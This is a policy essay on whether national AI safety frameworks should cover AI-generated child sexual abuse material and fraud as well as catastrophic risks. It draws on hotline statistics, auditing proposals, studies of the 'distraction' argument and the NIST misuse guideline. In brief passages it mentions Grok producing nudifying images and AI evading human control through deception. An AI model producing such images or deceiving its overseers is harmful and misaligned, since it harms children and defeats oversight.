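# Whether national AI safety frameworks should cover child sexual abuse material and fraud as well as catastrophic risks

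## The harms in question and the bodies that deal with them

Governments that publish guidance on AI risks, or that fund a public body to test AI models, have to decide which harms to cover. Most include a few extreme dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over AI systems. They differ over harms that are already common, especially child sexual abuse images and fraud. Some governments include these too, while others leave them to criminal law and existing regulators.

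Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images, video or other material showing the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) uses "AI CSAM" for any sexually explicit picture of a child created or edited with AI, including altered photographs of real children and wholly synthetic scenes. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent, including AI fakes. Since a sexual image of a child usually counts as CSAM, policy documents mostly use "NCII" to refer to images of adults. Fraud is deception for gain. Fraudsters use AI to clone voices, invent identities and write persuasive messages in bulk. Reported losses from fraud of all kinds run to billions of dollars a year in the United States alone.

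Child sexual abuse material and fraud are common harms, meaning that they already occur often and affect people one at a time. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a rare event that causes mass casualties or very large damage, and several laws define it by a number of deaths or a sum of money. An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and both institutes have since changed their names. Most such institutes have no power to regulate. They work mainly on frontier models, which are the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are general-purpose models that companies train on broad data and adapt to many tasks.

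### How AI-generated abuse material harms children

Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue against the view that AI-generated child sexual abuse material has no victims. They describe seven kinds of "known and potential" harm, the best documented of which fall on identifiable children.

Some children shown in AI-generated abuse material had never been sexually abused before. An offender, often a classmate, uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a child into a sexual one. In a survey by the American child-protection group Thorn, cited by Ó Ciardha and colleagues, one in ten minors knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. Portnoff, one of those colleagues, works at Thorn but wrote in a personal capacity. In Britain, under-18s can ask the Report Remove service to block sexual images of themselves from circulating. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving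 children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The children could not always know how the images were made, so these figures include ordinary photo editing as well as AI. According to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, 268 reports of suspected fakes had led to action on confirmed abuse material by the end of June.

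Offenders also use AI to make images of children who were already victims of abuse. Abuse images circulate for years, and one child's pictures have appeared more than 1.4 million times over two decades in submissions to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. AI lets offenders add new scenes to such a collection long after the abuse has ended. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds abuse material and works to remove it, found subscription sites offering the likenesses of known victims, according to its report *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

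Blackmail is a third route. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture and the offender then made one and used it to threaten the child. In a study by Thorn and NCMEC, cited by Ó Ciardha and colleagues, 11% of the financial sextortion reports in which analysts could identify the tactics involved a fabricated image.

Synthetic images also harm police work, though less visibly. When investigators receive a picture of an unknown child, they have to find out whether the child exists and needs rescue. Realistic fakes can lead them to search for a child who does not exist, and alterations to a real photograph may hide details that would have identified the child. IWF analysts used to recognise synthetic images by their glossy look, but this stopped working in 2025. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), they often recognise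 a picture as synthetic only because they already know the victim it depicts. Some defendants have claimed that genuine evidence of abuse was AI-generated. The companies that report images give investigators little help in telling which are synthetic. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted the reports had marked just over 11,000.

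The remaining harms in the list concern viewers and markets. Synthetic material is said to lower inhibitions, lead some people to commit other offences, and earn money for those who make it. The commercial harm is well documented, but the evidence on escalation is weaker. Ó Ciardha and colleagues, who draw on general theories of sexual offending and partly on work that predates today's image generators, write that AI material "may" act as a gateway, whereas IWF states without qualification that it raises the risk of contact offences. Even if it does not lead to other offences, the material still causes harm through altered photographs, blackmail and lost police time.

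### What the counts measure

In the newest figures, for the first half of 2026, the IWF hotline assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as meeting the legal definition of child sexual abuse, 40% more than the roughly 4,500 in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (bdnews24.com, 2026). Sources differ slightly on the 2025 total. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives 4,512, and the IWF's own page for 2025 gives 4,586, which would make the rise 38%.

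More importantly, the baseline covers only still images. IWF also found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, which brought the total for stills and videos to 8,029. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* puts the total for 2024 and 2025 at 15,036, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them stills. The number of stills therefore fell by about a third in 2025, and IWF's analysts think that makers of the material may have switched from stills to video. This means the first half of 2026 exceeded a low baseline, though its pace was also faster than that of 2024.

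These figures are counts of what a hotline found. The IWF cautions that the totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The number of images also differs from the number of children shown, because some makers produce large sets of images of the same child.

AI material is a small share of the total. The 4,586 AI stills from 2025 were 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that IWF recorded that year. Of the 312,030 confirmed reports given in Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), 491 contained realistic AI material, or roughly one in 640. The AI stills were more severe on average, with 23% in the most serious legal category compared with 15% of other images.

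NCMEC's numbers are far larger, but they count reports to its CyberTipline, which has taken reports from the public and online companies since 1998. US federal law requires American companies to report suspected abuse material once they become aware of it. In 2025 the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports containing 61.8 million files. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) linked 1.5 million of those reports to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024, though that total is hard to interpret without its breakdown.

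| What the AI-linked reports of 2025 concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Filings by Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| A link to AI, but too little detail to say how anyone used it | more than 200,000 |
| Users applying AI tools to existing abuse files | more than 145,000 |
| Users attempting to generate abuse material | more than 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
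| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation by chat | more than 3,000 |

Amazon's filings came from scans of its model training data and contained no information about an offender or a victim that police could act on. NCMEC's web page on generative AI now gives "more than 400,000" AI-linked reports for 2025, apparently because it excludes Amazon's. That is less than the 440,419 that NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) reported for the first six months alone. AI-linked reports make up about 7% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025 if Amazon's are included and about 2% if they are not.

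A report is a filing by a company or a member of the public. One filing may contain many files, and many files are copies. Of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025, 13.9 million were unique. Changes in the law can also change the number of reports without a matching change in abuse. After Congress extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking in 2024, platforms' reports of that crime rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, an increase NCMEC attributes to the new duty. When European Union law first barred platforms from voluntarily scanning for abuse material, in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*.

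The firmest and smallest count of children harmed comes from NCMEC, which knows of more than 275 identified direct victims of AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025. Many of them knew the offender in daily life. This count is a minimum, since most of the children depicted are never identified by name.

### Who dealt with these harms before

Several institutions were already working together on CSAM when the first AI safety institutes opened. A company that detects an image reports it to a hotline, which checks it, looks for signs of a child in immediate danger, and passes the case to the police force best placed to act. NCMEC works with law enforcement in 170 countries and territories, and in 2025 it escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent. Hotlines also turn confirmed images into hashes, digital fingerprints that platforms use to recognise copies. NCMEC shares 12.1 million of these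 with 78 companies, which all participate voluntarily. The system works best on copies. A human analyst has to review each new image first, which is one reason why a supply of easily produced new images strains the system.

Online-safety regulators came later. Australia set up a commissioner for children's safety online in 2015, and the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 gave the communications regulator, Ofcom, power to fine services that fail to deal with illegal content. These regulators supervise platforms, checking what each one hosts, how fast it removes content, and whether it has assessed its risks.

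A different set of bodies deals with fraud. Police investigate it, consumer agencies such as the US Federal Trade Commission collect complaints and sue, and financial regulators set rules for the banks that move the money. In October 2024 the UK's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to reimburse most victims whom a fraudster had tricked into making a transfer. Such a rule applies whether or not the fraudster used a synthetic voice on the phone.

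None of these bodies routinely examined AI models before release. Police and hotlines start from an image or a complaint, and a bank regulator starts from a payment. In its policy notes on the 2025 figures, IWF observed that British law did not require companies to test their systems before deployment or to share the results. An institute with technical staff and early access to models could in principle do this testing, and much of the disagreement over scope is about whether it should.

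### Counting events and estimating capabilities

CSAM and biological weapons have to be measured differently. There is no yearly count of AI-assisted biological attacks that could show a trend, so evaluators estimate what a model would enable. They ask it questions about laboratory work and compare its answers with those of experts, or they run trials in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another with only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what people could already do without it. An actual attack would also require several further steps, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection, and a test of the model captures few of them.

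Thousands of cases of AI-generated child sexual abuse material are on record, so no test is needed to establish that people can misuse image generators to make it. Published totals show that the problem is growing, but they are not broken down by the model that produced the images, so they do not show which developer's safeguards failed. Testing a model directly would help, but in most countries the tester would risk committing the crime under study.

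The harms also involve different models. Concern about biological weapons centres on frontier language models, which a handful of companies train at great expense and which an institute can ask to see before release. Much abuse material comes from image and video generators outside that group. Many of these are open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the model's parameters and anyone can run and alter it. IWF suggests that the release of several open video models in 2025 contributed to that year's surge in videos. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that no central authority can restrict the use of such a model once people have downloaded it. An institute that saw every frontier language model before release might therefore still see few of the systems most relevant to abuse material.

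The NCMEC figures also leave out what people do with models on private computers, because they depend on companies noticing what users do on their services. The large hosted services are still a real part of the problem, as the tens of thousands of attempts that companies reported in 2025 show, and governments can most easily hold the makers of these services to account.

Fraud has some features of both child sexual abuse material and catastrophic risks. Victims and banks count the losses, as hotlines count images, but a victim often cannot tell whether AI was used. The models used for fraud include the frontier language models that the institutes already test.

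### Listed, tested, enforced

A government can include a harm in three degrees, and debates about scope often run them together.

A harm is *listed* when a framework names it. The *Generative AI Profile*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in July 2024, lists synthetic child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery among twelve risks, alongside information about chemical and biological weapons. Developers are not legally required to follow the document.

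A harm is *tested* when a body measures it in actual models. The UK institute, for example, published results on frontier models' chemical and biological knowledge in May 2024, within months of its founding.

A harm is *enforced* against when a binding rule applies to it. Britain has made it a crime to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate child sexual abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison, according to bdnews24.com. British law also treats an AI-generated abuse image that looks like a photograph the same way as a real one.

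Legal coverage of a harm and public testing for it can develop separately. Criminal law applied to CSAM decades before any AI framework listed it, yet public bodies have hardly tested models for it. By contrast, the British institute tested models on knowledge about biological weapons while developers still gave it access by voluntary agreement and no British statute required them to act on its findings.

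## The reasons for one framework and for separate ones

A single framework could mean one list of harms, one testing body or one set of legal duties for developers. Supporters of separate frameworks mostly accept that child sexual abuse material and fraud are serious. They disagree with supporters of a single framework about who should deal with these harms, and about whether a body that studies catastrophic risks can take on more work without doing its main job worse.

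### Harms that are already happening

Critics of the focus on catastrophic risks often begin with the harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument is strong for CSAM because hotlines already count it, so officials don't need a forecast to show that the problem exists.

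However, a harm can be large even if it can't be counted. A government that funded work only on harms it could count would spend nothing on preventing a kind of disaster that had never happened, and it might have no data on one until it occurred.

Present misuse may also show whether safeguards work. Nobody can see a company's protections against biological misuse fail in real life without a disaster, but people try to get past its image filters every day. If they succeed easily, there is reason to doubt the company's other assurances. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, Elon Musk's AI company xAI included "abuse potential" among the model behaviours it evaluated. Within days, users were sending its chatbot Grok nearly 6,700 requests an hour for sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images, according to Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that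 reviews technology for families.

A failure of this kind does not show what caused it. Asked in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* how the images got past Grok's safety systems, the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn replied that outsiders could not see what those systems were. A filter may have broken, which would suggest weak engineering, or the company may have chosen a permissive policy on sexual images, which need not extend to questions about pathogens. Misuse of one product is better evidence of how a company is run than of how strong its other safeguards are.

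### Comparing a rare disaster with a common harm

One way to compare harms is by expected loss, which is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. As an invented example, suppose that each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe that kills a million people, and that offenders are certain to use AI to abuse 5,000 children. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 1,000 deaths a year, although in nearly every year it kills nobody.

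If one death and one abused child count equally, the abuse is five times as large a problem. The result is very different if the probability is a hundred times higher or lower.

| Yearly chance of the catastrophe (invented) | Expected deaths a year | Children abused a year (invented) | Larger loss if a death and an abused child count equally | The catastrophe ranks first only if one death outweighs |
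|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5,000 | Abuse, by 500 to 1 | more than 500 abused children |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Abuse, by 5 to 1 | more than 5 abused children |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 5,000 | Catastrophe, by 20 to 1 | more than one-twentieth of an abused child |

Forecasters have disagreed by a factor of 100 about the chance of human extinction from engineered pathogens. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median biorisk expert put it at 1%, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good forecasting record, put it at 0.01%. The medians were closer for lesser catastrophes from engineered pathogens, at 3% and 0.8%.

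In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several stated capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* modelled an epidemic started by a lone attacker and estimated that the yearly chance might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave science graduates substantial help. The report equates this increase to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. These figures imply that the average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people, so the invented figure of one million deaths is realistic.

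They also imply a price of roughly $8 million a death. A government could set a price on a child's abuse too and then rank harms in dollars, but that price would be a moral judgement expressed as a number. No measurement can establish how many cases of abuse equal one death, because abuse harms a person who goes on living, sometimes for decades with the images still in circulation. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) raises a similar objection to the casualty thresholds in AI companies' safety policies, asking who has the authority to define the value of a life.

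The lack of a common unit for comparing child abuse with deaths matters less when the probability of catastrophe is very high or very low. At a 1-in-10 yearly chance, the catastrophe ranks first unless the abuse of one child counts for more than 20 deaths, and few people would weight it that heavily. At 1 in 1,000, reasonable people could rank either harm first.

The size of a problem is in any case a poor guide to spending. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a testing team could either cut the 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe by a tenth or prevent 1% of the abuse. The first would save an expected 100 lives a year, and the second would protect 50 children. If a death and an abused child count equally, the team would do more good by reducing the risk of catastrophe, even though the abuse is five times as large a problem. If the team could prevent 5% of the abuse, it would do more good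 by working on that instead. Governments rarely know these percentages for either kind of harm.

### Whether smaller harms can build up to a catastrophe

The calculation treats the two harms as unconnected, an assumption Kasirzadeh (2024) questions in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. Most writing on the subject is about a "decisive" event, such as a superintelligent system escaping control. Kasirzadeh proposes an "accumulative" route, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

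The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance, such as a fault in an AI model, spreads to whatever depends on it. Effects from different sources reinforce each other, and each round of this leaves institutions less able to recover. Past some threshold, even a modest shock can cause several institutions to fail together.

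Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then AI-made disinformation has polluted public debate, criminals routinely break into household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents, and markets crash. People no longer believe the authorities, so governments cannot organise a recovery, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

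Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. A second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh agrees that the effects are complex and argues that this calls for better monitoring, but adds that the hypothesis still needs testing through simulation. For now, the hypothesis describes a possible route to catastrophe without estimating its likelihood.

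The argument fits fraud better than CSAM. The scenario includes identity theft and messages that impersonate people the victim trusts, and large-scale fraud could plausibly weaken confidence in banks, phone calls and official records. The scenario does not include CSAM, and Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. The case for acting on CSAM does not depend on whether it contributes to a collapse.

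The accumulative view does not lead to a single agency either. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of oversight bodies that each monitor their own sector and share data on emerging patterns, with central oversight of the most advanced AI. Under this plan, fraud regulators would keep their work but would have to share what they learned.

### One set of duties or a patchwork

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, is glad that legislators take child safety seriously but worries about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". He says in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* that federal law should ideally require companies to be transparent about their safety and security practices, and require audits of how well those practices work. Risks to children would be addressed within that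 larger framework.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists fraud, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery as misuse risks, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because an audit of only the flagship model can miss a riskier product elsewhere. Much of what an auditor would examine, such as who approves a release and what staff do after an incident, is the same for all these harms.

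A common framework can still treat some risks more thoroughly than others. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit assurance and suggest using higher levels for the risks that most concern the people relying on the audit. The lowest level is a review of one system, which typically takes a few weeks. At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

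To check their list of risks, Brundage and colleagues compared it with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log of harms involving AI. The incidents it missed either caused no very significant harm or did not involve frontier AI. The second group matters for CSAM because the proposal covers only general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, which excludes many of the image generators that offenders use. A single set of duties for frontier companies would prevent those companies from facing differing rules, but it would leave other developers uncovered. Brundage and colleagues also note that a reader could accept their approach to auditing and prefer a different list of risks. Their argument therefore supports common procedures more strongly than a common list.

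Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics who studies children's safety, draws a related distinction in the Transformer article between regulating harms and regulating the process that produces them. Livingstone prefers safety by design, which can also protect against risks that nobody has yet thought of. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compares AI products with car seats, which manufacturers have to test before children use them. Weiss expects the habit of looking for harmful behaviour before release to help with biological weapons and loss of control too. The habit may help, but the tests have little in common, since checking whether a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to become dependent on it doesn't measure its knowledge of virology.

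### What "safety" should mean

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, argues for breadth in *Safety first?* (2024) because it takes safety to mean protecting people and society from the whole range of harms that AI systems cause, from single incidents of misuse to structural damage. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a similar idea, the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They find the idea simple and appealing, but in tension with how people in the field often talk about their work.

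If "safety" covers every harm, however, the word no longer helps an agency decide what to do first. *Risk of What* extends safety to harms that are not physical, but not to systemic harms as such, because preventing those would mean taking responsibility for many undesirable outcomes. CSAM and fraud fall well inside this limit. They involve identifiable offenders and victims and are already crimes, so a government can include them without also covering inequality or the future of work.

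The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal is also less centralised than its definition suggests. It wanted the UK's AI Safety Institute, as the body was then called, to work with regulators in each sector on testing products in actual use, since testing a foundation model reveals little about the safety of an app built on it. It also wanted new laws to let the AI Safety Institute and those regulators obtain models and training data, and block unsafe releases. Its example was voice-cloning systems, which it described as "already enabling widespread fraud". A wide scope would thus come with powers that the AI Safety Institute did not have. It would also be expensive, as the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run.

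### Existing laws, different models and scarce staff

A common argument for separate frameworks is that existing laws already cover some of these harms. The US PROTECT Act covers AI-generated CSAM, as Hingorani (2024) points out in *Navigating AI regulation*, written for WeProtect Global Alliance, which campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children online. Ofcom has said that the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content could also extend to AI-generated CSAM. If an AI framework repeats these rules, companies may face two regulators for one offence, and each regulator may assume the other is acting.

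Yet those laws alone do not make a developer test its model before release. Hingorani does not treat them as sufficient, and concludes that the problem needs several kinds of regulation, with coordination and enforcement across sectors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thinks different problems need different names and different treatment. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a group long focused on existential risk, gives similar advice: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article for the news site Semafor, reports both views. Separate treatment suits open-weight image generators, because rules for frontier companies would not reach them. It suits fraud less well, because fraudsters also use the language models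 that institutes already test.

Staffing is perhaps the hardest constraint. Albergotti asks readers to imagine that the US workplace-safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions, and concludes that no agency has the capacity to deal with every effect of AI. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes expertise and staffing in government bodies as "uncomfortably scarce", and Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls the British institute, now named the UK AI Security Institute, the only well-resourced one. On this view, its specialists should do the work that nobody else can. The institute says that state evaluators are uniquely able to bring relevant information into assessments of national security risk. For example, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, it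 warned that Anthropic's Mythos model could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) proposes a division of labour based on nine auditing regimes. Public bodies would be directly involved in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private evaluators under public supervision would run tests that need only a model's outputs. Even so, a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees.

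These criteria do not clearly exclude common harms. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, list access to classified information and independence from AI companies among the reasons for a state institute to develop a test itself. But they warn against overestimating the need for security clearances, since much of the work on biological risk does not require one. They also argue that where a risk could cause harm soon and no adequate test exists, whoever can develop one fastest should do so.

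An institute can also widen its scope without doing all the work itself. Thurnherr and colleagues describe how it could develop tests jointly with outside experts or pay other organisations to develop them. Either arrangement would suit fraud, because banks and consumer agencies know the schemes better than AI researchers do. The rule that an institute's specialists should do only work that requires a state body may even favour including CSAM, because only the state can permit tests that would otherwise risk prosecution.

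### Political support and political attack

Child safety has more public support than almost any other part of AI policy. Transformer reports that 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of growth in the technology sector, and that 78% of the British public want safety checks on AI products before children can use them. The article argues that this support could also help with frontier risks, because measures such as transparency requirements would address both kinds of risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, whereas concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

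The support may not transfer so easily. Much of the campaigning that Transformer describes concerns chatbots that form emotional bonds with children or respond badly to talk of suicide. CSAM and fraud are different problems, and pathogens are even less related to this campaigning. Popular pressure can also produce narrow laws, such as age checks, that do nothing about other risks. In California, Common Sense Media backed a bill that originally would have required developers to put their products through a safety audit. Legislators weakened the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it could unintentionally ban children from using the products altogether.

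Albergotti made the opposite political prediction in a March 2024 article. If "AI safety" came to include disputed subjects such as bias and the diversity of generated images, conservatives might see all of it as "woke AI", and work on biological weapons risks would suffer too. Yudkowsky went further and guessed that some critics were broadening the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction.

In the same article Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the term had always been broad and that Britain had tried to narrow it. Nelson cited a November 2023 speech by Vice President Kamala Harris. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) reports that Harris called on governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Nelson took this to include young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, all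 concerns with some support in both parties.

Later events fit parts of both accounts. The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names, so the broad label did not last, as Albergotti had warned. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) calls the British change a potentially dangerous narrowing. But crime and child protection kept their support, as Nelson had argued. The British institute gained a team on criminal misuse, according to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, which describes a move away from ethical AI and towards security and crime. In the US Senate, members of both parties backed the GUARD Act, a bill to protect children who use AI. The timing alone does not show that partisan attacks caused the name changes, but it does suggest that bias and diversity were the politically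 risky additions and that CSAM and fraud were much safer.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics not only want frameworks to cover common harms but also say that talk of catastrophe draws attention and resources away from those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the premises of this "Distraction Argument". According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for hypothetical systems, and these effects together distract from real harms.

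Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported. They think ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better than fear of extinction does. In 2024, Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They concede some trade-offs. For example, cleaning training data of bias and toxic material may help with present harms and do nothing about existential ones. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the question.

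Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

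Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how large their impact would be. If the Distraction Argument is right, headlines about extinction should lower the ratings for immediate harms. The table gives the main changes among people who read those headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so the P values include a correction for the number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

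| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
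| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only result suggesting that they distracted people from immediate harms was a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of those harms in May. This result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In June, participants in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely.

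*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a forum post, takes Hoes and Gilardi's paper to have shown that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In their results, they report only that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Their participants read a handful of headlines once, which is far less exposure than years of news coverage. The immediate harms that worried people most were bias, misinformation and lost jobs, so the findings apply to CSAM and fraud only by analogy.

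They provide even less evidence about public spending. People can grow more worried about two risks at once, but an evaluator who spends a month testing a model's knowledge of pathogens cannot spend the same month on voice cloning. To find out whether concern about catastrophe has displaced agencies' other work, a researcher would need to know how they divided their staff and money before and after that concern grew. Newsom's bills don't help much either, because a legislature can pass laws on both deepfakes and catastrophic risk in the same session.

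## The US guideline on misuse and the body that wrote it

The American AI Safety Institute listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material in a single guideline on misuse. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. The guideline, NIST AI 800-1, is voluntary, and NIST has no power to fine an AI company or stop a release.

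### What the two drafts cover

The first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (July 2024) gives four examples of deliberate misuse in its introduction: developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyberattacks; deception and obfuscation; and generating child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery of real people. The second draft (January 2025) drops deception and obfuscation and keeps the other three.

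Both drafts describe weapons as a future danger and CSAM and NCII as "current harms". The institute included a harm that hotlines already count alongside harms that may never happen, which was part of what critics of the focus on catastrophe had asked for. Other parts of the scope changed between the drafts.

| Part of the scope | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Any harm from deliberate misuse | Harm to public safety or national security from deliberate misuse |
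| Example of a future harm | A novel biological weapon | A biological or chemical weapon |
| Examples of current harms | CSAM and NCII | CSAM and NCII |
| Risks left out by name | Bias, discrimination, hallucination, accidents | Accidents |
| Image generators | A note puts some of them outside the scope | The note no longer mentions them |
| Marginal risk | Part of one recommended practice | Part of the scope itself |

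The guideline covers only harms that somebody causes on purpose. It therefore includes CSAM, a common harm, but excludes the catastrophic risk of losing control over an AI system that nobody has misused. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) accepted this limit but called misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, an equally important concern. It asked NIST to expand the guideline to cover misalignment or to write similar guidelines on it.

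### Which models count

The guideline applies only to "dual-use foundation models", a term that President Biden defined in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means it learns patterns without human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and can be used in a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

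The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber operations, and evading human control through deception. None of these resembles CSAM, but the words "such as" leave room for other tasks. The institute could therefore add CSAM without contradicting the order, provided it treated the abuse of individual children as a serious risk to public safety.

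Size and breadth are greater obstacles. Many image generators have fewer parameters than the definition requires, and they do only one kind of task. In a note to the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute gave "some generative image models" as an example of smaller, specialised models that people can misuse but that the guideline does not cover. It removed those words from the second draft but did not change the definition, so the guideline still does not cover such models. It does cover a large general-purpose model that can also make pictures, if that model meets the other conditions.

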